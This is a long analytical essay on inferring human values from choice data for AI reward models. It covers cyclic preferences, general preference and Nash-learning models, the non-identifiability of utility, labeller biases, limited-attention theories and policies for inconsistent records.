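Pairwise labels may also be too little to show how labellers disagree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the different types of labeller in a group requires rankings of three or more answers. For example, suppose half the labellers in a group rank a, b, c and the other half rank c, b, a. If each labeller compares only one pair, every pair splits 50–50. The same would happen in a group where half ranked a, c, b and the other half b, c, a, so pairwise labels can't distinguish the two groups. Full rankings would, because everyone in the first group puts b in the middle and everyone in the second puts c there.

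### Scores that allow a cycle

A model can represent cycles if its score depends on both answers together. According to Benavoli and Azzimonti, economists have used such two-argument functions for non-transitive preferences, and machine learning engineers use them because they turn preference learning into a classification task. But the model needs a lot of data to learn whatever transitivity people's preferences do have.

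The general preference model gives each answer a list of numbers, or vector, in place of a single reward. In two dimensions we can picture each answer as a point on a clock face. An answer beats every other answer less than half a turn clockwise from it, most strongly at a quarter turn. With a at 12 o'clock, b at 4 and c at 8, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. In general the score is

s(x, y) = v(x)ᵀ W v(y)

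where v(x) is the vector for x and W is a matrix chosen so that s(x, y) = −s(y, x). The logistic function turns the score into a probability, as before. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reports near-perfect accuracy for this model on cyclic preferences, and much lower accuracy for Bradley–Terry, as we would expect of a model that can only rank.

The clock also shows a weakness. No fourth answer can beat all three, because a, b and c never fit within half a turn. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that more dimensions help but don't solve the problem. For any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle leaves no room for an answer that beats everything in it. They therefore add an ordinary reward to the score:

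s(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + v(x)ᵀ W v(y)

An answer with a high enough r now beats every answer in the cycle. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can pick the best of several answers. For the general preference model, the table shows the better of two versions.

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
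| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

These gains are small. They are also weak evidence that human preferences are cyclic, because a model has little need to represent cycles on a benchmark with correct answers. Huang and colleagues also highlight a gain on questions with several equally valid answers, from 73.53% to 74.51% for the Llama model. All the scores on that part of the benchmark are multiples of 1/102, so the gain probably comes from a single question.

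The second part of the formula doesn't reliably measure how cyclic people's preferences are, because the formula separates cycles from the ranking only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the supposedly cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ranking.

### Training without a ranking

If preferences are cyclic, there may be no best answer for a language model to give. Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, looks instead for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. A policy here is a set of probabilities for giving each answer. In symbols, the method solves

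max over π of min over π′ of P(π over π′)

where P(π over π′) is the probability that a person prefers an answer from policy π to one from policy π′. For the cycle in which each answer beats the next 60% of the time, the solution gives each answer a third of the time.

These probabilities don't measure how much people value each answer. Suppose c now beats a 90% of the time and the other two figures stay at 60%. The solution then gives b two thirds of the time, and a and c one sixth each. The win rates for b haven't changed. The policy gives b more often because c now beats a more often, and b does well against a policy that relies on c.

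Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without exact ties, the solution is a single answer if and only if that answer beats every other by a majority. Cycles among the other answers then make no difference. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the policy always gives the fourth. When no answer beats all the others, the policy mixes answers, which they see as an advantage because minority preferences keep some influence.

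Near-ties cause a different problem, because the Nash objective alone can fail to decide between two options. The person with the threshold splits 50–50 between a and b, splits 50–50 between b and c, and always takes a over c. Always giving a and always giving b are both valid Nash solutions, since neither policy ever loses more than half the time. Bradley–Terry puts a above b because only a clearly beats c. In practice, the penalty for departing from the original model would probably decide between the two Nash solutions.

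Huang and colleagues trained language models with a method of this kind that first emphasises the ranking and later gives more weight to the cyclic part. With preference models built on Gemma-2B, their full method had a win rate of 46.8% on Arena-Hard, as decided by an AI judge. With a standard training method, Bradley–Terry had a win rate of 40.9% and the general preference model 42.1%. The full method changed both the preference model and the training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of allowing cycles.

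As of March 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* found no study that had directly tested whether policies trained in this way satisfy GARP or the strong axiom, a stricter no-cycle condition. There is reason to expect failures. If a policy found the Nash solution on every menu, the 60% cycle would lead it to choose a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}, reproducing the cycle. Such a test would need a convincing equivalent of a shopper's budget, since the survey notes that researchers testing language models have had to treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase.

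## Does passing the test show that the recovered ranking is what the person values?

Suppose a labeller wants accurate answers but always overrates long ones. Three answers are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the labeller for their accuracy, but their length makes them seem better by 0, 2 and 4. The labeller therefore chooses as if they were worth 3, 4 and 5. These choices never form a cycle, but they reverse the order the labeller cares about.

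If a bias adds a fixed amount b(x) to the value v(x) of each option x, the person chooses according to v(x) + b(x). These sums still rank the options, so the choices pass every acyclicity test, with or without a threshold. Collecting more choices of the same kind won't expose the bias, and neither will asking the person to reconsider conflicting choices, because there are none.

### Why behaviour doesn't identify a utility

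*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function R, which gives the value of each outcome, and a planner p, which is everything that turns R into behaviour, including the person's biases. Even if an observer knew what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward function would fit that behaviour when combined with some planner, because the planner might produce it regardless of the reward.

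Take a canteen diner who always picks soup over curry and curry over salad. At least three explanations fit:

- The diner likes soup best and takes the dish they like most.
- The diner likes salad best and takes the dish they like least.
- The diner has no preference and follows a fixed rule of soup, then curry, then salad.

Adding a threshold does not rule out the reversed ranking. If the diner accepts every dish within δ of the best, we can reverse the sign of every utility and describe the same choices as accepting every dish within δ of the worst.

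Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second and third explanations, which most people would dismiss as far-fetched. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates its planner and reward. Any such program needs only a little extra code to generate the behaviour, by running the planner on the reward. A program that generates the behaviour needs only a little extra code to produce the third explanation, in which the person does all this and wants nothing. That explanation is therefore about as short as any can be. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward also takes little extra code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite.

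They conjecture, with a less formal argument, that the explanation we would endorse is longer than these because it must specify the size of every bias. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the explanation would have to account for why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument also assumes a programming language in which the manipulations above are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but only by building that explanation into the language.

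In their poker example, Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. Her call is rational in both cases, even though the goals are opposites. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help us tell which goal she has, but only if we assume that she is then trying to get what she wants.

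Economists can defend revealed preference by saying they only want to predict behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the logarithm of each choice's probability always fits perfectly as a reward. If a diner takes soup 60% of the time, curry 30% and salad 10%, the rewards are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, whether the diner chooses by taste or by habit. But the paper also cites work showing that some predictions about new situations hold even when the data don't fully determine the reward. That helps an economist forecasting sales, but not an AI system choosing for the diner, which would serve salad, the dish the diner chooses least, if its reward had the wrong sign.

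### Adding assumptions about error

The usual reply is to accept the theorem and add an assumption that we can't infer from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They note that people must share some of them, since we often agree about what someone else wants and what mistakes they made. The threshold model includes the normative assumption that people accept options near the top of their ranking, not the bottom. This assumption rules out the diner who secretly prefers salad, but not the labeller who overrates long answers.

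Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for assumptions that would let an observer learn a person's errors from data. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This isn't enough, because it is also true of someone who consistently pursues the opposite of what they want. They therefore added a second assumption, either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks. If the observer knows this, they can learn the person's errors in those tasks and correct for them in others. An engineer might do this for the labeller by including questions with known correct answers and measuring how often the labeller prefers a long wrong answer to a short correct one.

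In their tests with simulated people, learning the errors could work better than assuming the wrong ones. However, they used a neural network to imitate the person's planning, and the network's inaccuracies far outweighed this benefit.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. An observer would then give more weight to choices made after longer thought. The assumption may rule out the perverse explanations, in which people work against their own goals, since it's hard to see how that could be a good use of effort. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered similar ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply in practice.

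Stronger assumptions let an observer recover more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning what to do. If the observer assumes only that they do about as well as possible in the long run, the observer can infer their favourite action in each situation but not how they rank the others. If the observer assumes that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, the observer can infer much more, but people would have to estimate those values perfectly to behave that way.

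An error can even be informative if the observer knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole no matter which reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one it is.

Another approach is to intervene. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from their successes and failures. Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, but the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. The user then sees success rates of 90% and 70%, and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options actually succeed that often. Someone who sees only the choices can't tell the two users apart, however long they watch.

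Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect confirmation bias by making a trusted option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user stops choosing it, while a user who discounts failures of trusted options keeps choosing it. The same test can miss a fixed bias. For example, a user who mistakes some successes for failures, but never the reverse, responds to a run of failures as an unbiased user would.

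### The same choices under another model

Besides fitting choices that don't reflect what a person values, a threshold model can fail to fit choices that do. Suppose someone chooses x from {x, y, z} and z from {x, z}, finding nothing else acceptable each time. The first choice puts x above z and the second puts z above x, so no threshold model fits.

Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay proposed a different model, the theory of limited attention, in 2012. In it, a person notices only some of the options on a menu and picks the best of those. The theory assumes that removing an unnoticed option doesn't change what the person notices. In our example, removing y changed the choice, so the person must have noticed y on the full menu. They took x instead, so x is better than y. We can't tell where z ranks. It may be the best option, overlooked on the full menu, or the worst,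 taken from the pair because the person overlooked x.

*Bounded Rationality and Limited Datasets* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2020), the working paper behind the article on missing menus, restates the test for limited attention. When the observer knows the choice from every menu, the theory fits if and only if the comparisons that this rule reveals contain no cycle. This is also an acyclicity test, but it derives different comparisons from the same choices.

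With only three options, nobody can fail that test. The rule can only place the option chosen from the full menu above one or both of the others, so it can't produce a cycle. Even the canteen diner, who picks soup over curry, curry over salad and salad over soup, passes. If that diner takes soup from the full menu, removing curry changes the choice to salad, so under the theory, soup counts as better than curry.

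This leniency means that a person's choices can fit the theory without revealing any preferences. Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, point out that this happens whenever the choices also fit the classical model, because the person may have noticed only the option they took each time. In experimental data, the theory revealed no preferences for 63% of subjects. Freer and Nosratabadi therefore added the assumption that people notice at least two options on every menu. This revealed at least 5 of the 45 possible comparisons for every subject, and 9 on average. Fewer than 1% of the subjects who fitted the original theory failed to fit the stricter one.

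In our example, the extra assumption determines the whole ranking. The person must have noticed both options in {x, z}, so z is better than x. They must then have overlooked z on the full menu but noticed y, so x is better than y.

| Model | Fits both choices? | What the choices reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, with only the chosen option acceptable | no | – |
| Threshold, with other options perhaps acceptable too | yes | nothing |
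| Limited attention | yes | x above y |
| Limited attention, with at least two options noticed | yes | z above x, x above y |

A failed test therefore counts against a particular model and leaves open whether the person has a ranking. If people do choose with limited attention, a gate based on the weak axiom would reject the only choices that reveal anything about their rankings.

### What the person is trying to do

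Sen (1993) makes a more basic objection in *Internal Consistency of Choice*. He argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a dinner guest takes nothing when only one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. If x is the apple the guest takes, y the other apple and z taking nothing, these are the same choices as in the table.

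The guest would like an apple but is too polite to take the last one. A limited attention model fits these choices but gives the wrong ranking. The standard version ranks one apple above another that is just as good, and the stricter version ranks having nothing above having an apple. Sen's argument also applies to choices that pass the test. A guest who always took the apple would look perfectly consistent, but if they had meant to be polite, they would fail by their own standard.

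One reply is to describe the options more fully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different acts, so a guest who does only the second is not being inconsistent. But if every change to the menu creates new options, no option appears on two menus, and no choices can conflict. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and that requires knowing what the guest cares about, as Sen argued.

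The better reply seems to be that a consistency test can examine an assumption about someone's aims without judging whether the person is rational. If an engineer assumes that the guest cares only about fruit, the two choices show that the assumption is wrong. If the choices had passed, the engineer would know only that they fit the assumption.

### Is there a ranking underneath?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that people may have no benchmark ranking at all. They criticize preference purification, in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. They object that economists who do this imagine an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without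 explaining how that agent could come to have a complete ranking.

In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it. Other students, who chose between receiving a mug and receiving money, valued it at $3.12. Being given the mug first seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

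They also imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but none of his limits of attention, information, reasoning or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this may not settle which is better overall. If it doesn't, he can follow his inclination to take whichever is at the front without making an error. If the cafeteria always put the cake in front, Joe's choices would never conflict, and an observer would conclude that he prefers cake.

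Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, customers who choose a more expensive tariff because the pricing is complicated have presumably failed to get what they want. The candy-bar shopper is in a similar position, because the bars can be ranked by price whether or not the shopper notices. A benchmark for judging choices is much more plausible in these cases than in a choice between cake and fruit.

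Daniel Hausman, a philosopher who defends preference purification, denies that it requires an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* develops a version of this reply using structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person arrived at them. On this account, purified preferences belong to the coherent set of attitudes closest to the person's actual ones. This answers the complaint about psychology, but several coherent sets may be equally close, just as three rankings fit the canteen cycle equally well.

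### Preferences and values

Even a complete and stable ranking may describe someone's values poorly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept, because it ranks one option above another without giving a reason. Honesty, health and beauty are "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate. People construct their preferences from such values and from their reasons for acting. A system given only the preferences is therefore unlikely to generalise to new options in ways the person would endorse. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) likewise objects that preferences bundle values indiscriminately with other signals.

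Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in for them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values have no common scale. Their example is a choice between country A, which is democratic but where you risk severe poverty, and country B, which is materially secure but has no political freedom. Someone may think neither is better without thinking they are equally good. That person may find B just as hard to compare with A+, which is A with a slightly lower risk of poverty.

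An observer using the acyclicity test can easily infer an order between options the person doesn't rank. Suppose A+ is a better version of A, and the person accepts every option that isn't clearly worse than another on the menu. They accept both options from {A, B} and from {A+, B}, but only A+ from {A, A+}. From all three, they accept A+ and B and reject A, so R puts B above A. Adding A+ to {A, B} makes them reject A, so Q puts A+ above B. The choices pass the test, and the observer recovers the ranking A+, B, A, although the person sees no order between B and either version of A.

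The test detects the error if someone also offers B+, a slightly improved version of B. The person accepts A and B+ from {A, B, B+} but rejects B, so R now ranks A above B. R already ranked B above A, so the two rankings form a cycle. The test can therefore detect values that the person can't compare, but here only because the menus include improved versions of both options.

Engineers can reply that a utility function needn't treat preferences as basic. It could score each option for honesty, helpfulness and so on, and combine the scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this approach, but object that it still assumes people can always trade one value off against another.

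Hausman's view suggests a better defence of using choices to infer values. As Infante and colleagues describe it, he denies that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well, but thinks preferences are usually good evidence of well-being because people tend to base them on reasonable beliefs about what will benefit them. Choices could be evidence of values in the same way. They would be better evidence if the person was well informed and free from distorting influences, which an acyclicity test can't establish.

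### A value or a surface feature?

Suppose someone always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatment, and all of these doctors happen to work in family medicine. An AI assistant might conclude that the person values a say in their own treatment, or just that they like family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test of which kind of conclusion language models draw.

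The experiment paired 11 values, including justice and avoiding harm, with superficial features such as formal or informal language. In the first set of choices, a value and a feature always went together, so a user might repeatedly choose a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that promotes justice. The test question then swapped the features and asked whether the same user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. The score is the share of answers that follow the value, so random guessing would score 0.50.

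Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta averaged 0.30 over about 105,000 answers, and all nine scored below chance. Showing them more of the user's choices made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Scores varied by value, from well below average for fidelity to 0.51 for tradition. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, and telling them to go by the underlying value raised it only to 0.33.

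The average of 0.30 shows whether the models favoured the value or the feature as an explanation. Both explained the user's earlier choices equally well, so the average doesn't by itself show that the models misread the evidence. The 0.33 is more troubling because those instructions made it clear which explanation to use. The models did well when Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which values the options represented, so they seem to have difficulty working out the value from the choices.

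We don't know how people would score on the benchmark. In one check, people correctly predicted 91% of a user's choices, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred, and the options hadn't yet been swapped. The models only read the choices in a prompt, so the benchmark doesn't show what a reward model would learn from training on them. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may do better.

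The user in this benchmark is perfectly consistent, choosing the same value and the same feature every time. All 40 of their choices would pass an acyclicity test, but the test wouldn't show whether they chose for the value or for the feature. If the user chooses reliably, a single answer to the swapped question, where one option has the value and the other has the feature, would show which matters more to them.

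## Should failing the test stop the inference?

An engineer can fit a reward model to choices that contain a cycle as easily as to choices that don't, so someone has to decide in advance what to do if the choices fail the test. That decision matters a lot in Frick's example with three replies, where the user ticks both replies whenever two are on the screen, but only z when x, y and z appear together. These choices form a cycle in S but not in R.

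### Refusing after any cycle

The strictest policy is to infer nothing from a record that contains a cycle. Economists tend to imply this policy more than they defend it. In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, for example, Bouacida and Martin (2021) call a revealed preference relation with a cycle unsuitable for judging what is good for a person, but they then study other relations that avoid cycles.

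The best argument for refusing to infer values is that a cycle can make the choices that form it uninformative. The diner described earlier has a clear ranking of three dishes but errs on one pair in ten. If the three choices contain no cycle, the dish that wins twice is the diner's true favourite 89% of the time. If they do contain a cycle, three rankings fit equally well, and an engineer who picks one of them at random finds the favourite only a third of the time, the same as guessing without any data.

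Rejecting the whole record is much harder to justify. Over 30 separate triples, this diner will very probably produce at least one cycle, but about 27 of the triples will have none, and a strict test would discard those too.

The engineer must also decide what the system does after it refuses to infer someone's values. A system that chooses someone's lunch can ask them what they want. But if an engineer drops one labeller's record from a pooled data set, the reward model will still score answers for people like that labeller, using only the other labellers' preferences.

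### Refusing beyond a set degree

Tolerating some inconsistency avoids most false alarms, which is the reason to use cut-offs such as Varian's 0.95. But who fails depends on how inconsistency is measured. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose the swaps index. For any candidate ranking, they count how many options on each menu rank above the one the person chose, and average this count over all the choices. The index is the lowest average across all rankings. On a menu of ten, choosing the second-best option adds one swap and choosing the worst adds nine. The Houtman–Maks index counts each as one choice to delete.

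Apesteguia and Ballester applied the swaps index to an experiment in which 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 each chose from 11 menus. Seventy of them were perfectly consistent. The swaps index ranked the other 58 almost the same way as the Houtman–Maks index, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but its correlation with the critical cost-efficiency index was only 0.51. Excluding people by the swaps index could therefore remove quite different people than excluding the same number by the critical cost-efficiency index.

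Apesteguia and Ballester report the score alongside the best-fitting ranking, as a measure of how far to trust that ranking, rather than using it to decide whether to infer one. When the score is high, they suggest drawing conclusions only about options where the violations are less severe, or adopting a specific model of imperfect choice. This seems better than a cut-off, which would treat a perfectly consistent record the same as one that barely passes.

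### The ranking that contradicts the fewest choices

The ranking with the fewest swaps is a candidate for what the person wants. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that it is the person's true ranking under two conditions. Every menu must appear in the record, and the person must choose the better option in each pair more often than the worse one, counting all menus that contain both. People meet the second condition, for example, if they perceive each option's utility with independent random error, or if they usually take the best option but sometimes make a mistake. *The swaps index for consumer choice*, by Lu and Netzer, extends the result to shoppers with budgets.

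The second condition can fail if people overlook good options, because they may then rarely choose the best one. Near-ties cause less trouble. Someone who picks at random among acceptable options never accepts a worse option while rejecting a better one, so over many choices they pick the better option at least as often as the worse one. No other ranking then contradicts fewer of their choices than the true ranking does, though some may contradict equally few.

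Suppose the user with three replies has to pick one each time, and picks at random among those they would have ticked. The ranking with the fewest swaps puts z first, because the user always picks z from the full menu. The user's way of choosing favors neither x nor y over the other. If the record contains 20 picks between x and y, there is an 82% chance that they don't split exactly 10–10, and the method will then rank one above the other by luck.

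When every menu has two options, each contradicted choice counts as exactly one swap, so this method gives the same result as deleting the fewest choices and can't resolve the canteen cycle either.

### Removing or repeating the contradictory choices

Engineers who delete cycles from comparison data follow a more selective policy, which is appealing because most of a record is usually sound. With the three replies, however, the smallest deletion that works is the choice from the full menu. Removing it leaves three near-ties, which a monotone threshold can explain, while removing any one of the pairs leaves a cycle. But that choice is the only evidence that z is better than anything.

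Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, consider several grounds for setting choices aside. One is that the choices are isolated anomalies in an otherwise coherent pattern. This ground requires a rule for how large a pattern must be before it counts, because any choice is coherent by itself. Another is that the choices differ from what the person does most often. Bernheim and Rangel object that the rare choice may be the better guide, for instance if the person understands the options only when someone presents them in an unusual way.

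They are more sympathetic to removing a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the menu. Suppose someone chooses x after hearing the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we should trust the choice of x. An engineer could similarly drop labels that someone gave too quickly to have read both answers. This would also catch careless labels that happen to be consistent, which a search for cycles misses.

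Instead of deleting cyclic choices, an engineer can ask the labeller to choose again, since people often revise these choices when they see the cycle. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between two earlier choices is just one more choice. If it deserves priority because the person chose to give it priority, we have to ask why that decision deserves priority, and so on without end. The engineer can reply that the later choice was better informed, which is plausible if the labeller had misread an answer, but less so if they changed their mind.

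Repeating the question might not help with the three replies, because a user who thought the two kinds of screen were different tasks would tick the same replies again. A new question, such as which of x and z they would rather receive, would be more informative.

### Falling back on a weaker model

An engineer can also treat a failed test as a reason to try a more permissive model. The general satisficing model, for example, fits the three replies and ranks z above x and y.

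Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, used data from two experiments in which people chose from menus drawn from four or five options. Most people's choices fitted the classical model. Nearly all the rest fitted either a limited attention model or shortlisting, in which people eliminate some options by one criterion and choose among the others by a second. But the paper also shows that this flexibility can have a drawback, because such models can usually explain the same choices in many different ways.

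One of their examples is the canteen cycle, with the diner choosing soup from the full menu. Shortlisting explains these choices in 12 ways, limited attention in 11, and a variant of limited attention called overwhelming choice in 6. Some of these explanations contradict each other. In one limited attention explanation, the diner ranks soup first but overlooks it when it is paired with salad. In one overwhelming choice explanation, the diner ranks soup last but notices only soup when offered soup and curry, or all three dishes.

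Both explanations fit all four choices, so an engineer who trusted a model because it fitted them could serve this diner either their favourite dish or their least favourite.

### Always fitting a noise model

Engineers who train reward models generally fit the same noise model whatever the choices look like. The argument for this is that everybody makes errors, and with enough data the errors may average out. The theorem about the swaps index supports this argument, as long as better options are chosen more often than worse ones.

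If the user with three replies picks at random among the acceptable ones, a Bradley–Terry fit to the pairs gives all three replies equal scores. Luce's 1959 rule lets us include the full menu. With equal numbers of picks from every menu, the best fit gives z about 2.56 times the utility of x or y. It predicts that z is chosen 72% of the time against either of them and 56% of the time from the full menu, but the true figures are 50% and 100%. The fitted order is reasonable, but an engineer who looked only at the scores wouldn't know how badly the model describes the choices.

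Treating every contradiction as noise can also hide a real difference. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, studies people who use different rankings in different contexts, and groups whose members have different rankings. Liang's method chooses the number of rankings, k, that gives the lowest value of

k + λ × (number of choices that none of the k rankings explains)

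where λ sets the cost of leaving a choice unexplained. Suppose one ranking leaves 30 of 100 choices unexplained, two leave 4, and three leave none. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 4, 2.4 and 3, so the method infers two rankings.

In data on milk purchases by 500 Danish households, five rankings explain all the choices, but the fifth accounts for only eight of the 500 observations, so Liang treats it as noise. With enough data, the method finds the right number of rankings if errors are rare and the rankings differ enough. Identifying the rankings is usually impossible, even without errors, because different sets of rankings can allow exactly the same choices.

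### Keeping only what no choice contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel themselves propose keeping all the relevant choices and drawing fewer conclusions from them. In their terms, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available, so a single choice of y from any menu that contains x removes the ranking.

This relation can't contain a cycle if the observer knows what the person chooses from every menu. Suppose the person unambiguously chose soup over curry, curry over salad, and salad over soup. On a menu of all three, soup would rule out curry, curry would rule out salad, and salad would rule out soup, leaving nothing to choose. But the person must choose something, so at least one of the three rankings is false. The same argument rules out longer cycles.

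The proof that the relation is acyclic requires a choice from the menu that contains the whole cycle. Bernheim and Rangel show that if the record has only pairs, the relation can be cyclic. Reward-model engineers usually have only pairs, so adopting the relation won't rule out cycles unless they also show labellers longer menus. Purchase records have the same problem, since no household shops from every possible budget. In Bouacida and Martin's data, the relation had a cycle for about 19% of households.

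Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other relation can rank more pairs without sometimes ranking another option on the menu above the one the person chose. But their relation often leaves close options unranked. It ranks none of the three replies, because the user ticks both replies from every pair. It also ranks nothing for the user in Frick's four-reply example, who passes the acyclicity test, because that user ticks everything when shown all four replies. For the same user, S ranks five of the six pairs.

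The rankings that survive are reliable for anyone who fits a threshold model, even if the threshold shrinks on larger menus. If the person never accepts y when x is available, then they reject y when x is the only alternative, so x is better.

A second relation from the same paper ranks more pairs. It puts x above y if, when both are available, the person never accepts y without x but at least once accepts x without y. It ranks z above the other two replies. But it can contain a cycle even when the record is complete. If a diner's choices from the three pairs form a cycle but the diner accepts all three dishes from the full menu, this relation contains the whole cycle, while the unambiguous relation ranks none of the dishes.

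Real choices are often more informative. Bouacida and Martin studied 102 students choosing among payment plans, and ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone. Ordinary revealed preference produced cycles for 53% of the students and all the households. For people with such cycles, the unambiguous relation still narrowed each menu to about 1.3 options on average. This narrowing probably depends on people being fairly consistent. An earlier version of *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* found that the relation gives no clear guidance for most of the choices people could hypothetically have made.

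Hiroki Nishimura's transitive core is more cautious. It keeps the ranking of x over y only if everything that beats x also beats y, and x beats everything that y beats. It keeps nothing from the three canteen pairs, and it never produced a cycle in Bouacida and Martin's data. This makes it better suited to labellers' comparisons, if the labellers compared every pair. If they preferred a to b and b to c but never compared a with c, it drops both rankings even though no comparison contradicts them.

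### Seven answers from one record

The table shows what each policy infers from the user with three replies. The noise model and the ranking with the fewest contradictions need picks instead of ticks, so those rows assume the user picks at random among the acceptable replies.

| Policy | Inference about x, y and z |
|---|---|
| Refuse after any cycle in S | none |
| Refuse if more than 10% of menus must go | none, because one menu in four must go |
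| Delete the fewest menus | no order |
| Fit the general satisficing model | z above x and y |
| Fit a noise model to all the menus | z above x and y |
| Find the ranking with the fewest contradictions | z first, then x and y in an order decided by luck |
| Keep only uncontradicted rankings | no order |

Which answer is right depends on why the user ticked only z. If the user became more demanding when there were three replies, they do think z is the best. But perhaps the screen with three replies allowed only one tick and showed z at the top, and the user ticked the first passable reply. The policies that put z first would then treat an effect of the layout as a preference. The ticks are the same under both explanations, but the engineer can check how many ticks the screen allowed and where it showed z.

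### Should an observer model the chooser?

Economists disagree about whether to interpret inconsistent choices through a model of how people choose. Manzini and Mariotti argue for models in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, but acknowledge that models raise their own problems. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* favours defining welfare directly in terms of choice, because models need assumptions about people's objectives that may be impossible to verify.

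Bernheim and Rangel's relation still relies on assumptions. Suppose a diner would like the fish best but never sees it, because the canteen lists it on the back of the menu. The diner never chooses fish when soup is available, so the relation puts soup above fish. A model of limited attention could leave open which one the diner prefers. Bernheim and Rangel would answer that if we know the diner didn't see the fish, we should set those choices aside. Both approaches therefore rely on evidence about how the person chose. Without it, Bernheim and Rangel take uncontradicted choices at face value, while a model builder has to assume something about how the person chose.

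Bernheim and Rangel treat choices as a guide to welfare, whatever lies behind them, and don't claim to uncover a person's true objectives. An engineer who wants to learn values can't easily take that view, because the engineer is trying to find out what lies behind the choices.

A system that has to act can at least see when a pair is unranked and ask the person about it, but it has no such sign when a ranking is false. This favours the model-free approach when asking takes little effort. A model is more attractive when the system can't ask and there is independent evidence that the person chooses as the model describes.

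### Did consistency predict accuracy?

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) provides direct evidence on whether inconsistent choices are worth using. In the study, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs of money lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received only a person's choices, and another only the instructions. Each copy then predicted the person's choices from 13 new pairs.

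The copy with the person's earlier choices predicted 74% of the later choices correctly, compared with 71% for the copy with the written instructions and 65% for the model with no information about the person. As few as two earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions. A standard noise model, expected utility theory with logistic noise, did just as well as the AI with the choices. Ellis and Huang fitted it to each person's first 13 choices, without screening anyone for consistency, and it predicted 75% of the later ones.

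Ellis and Huang examined whether consistency mattered, but they measured it by violations of expected utility theory, not by cycles. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The theory forbids this combination because the second choice is the same as the first with both chances divided by four. Yet a ranking of the four lotteries can explain both choices. Answers to the questions they used for this measure could never have formed a cycle.

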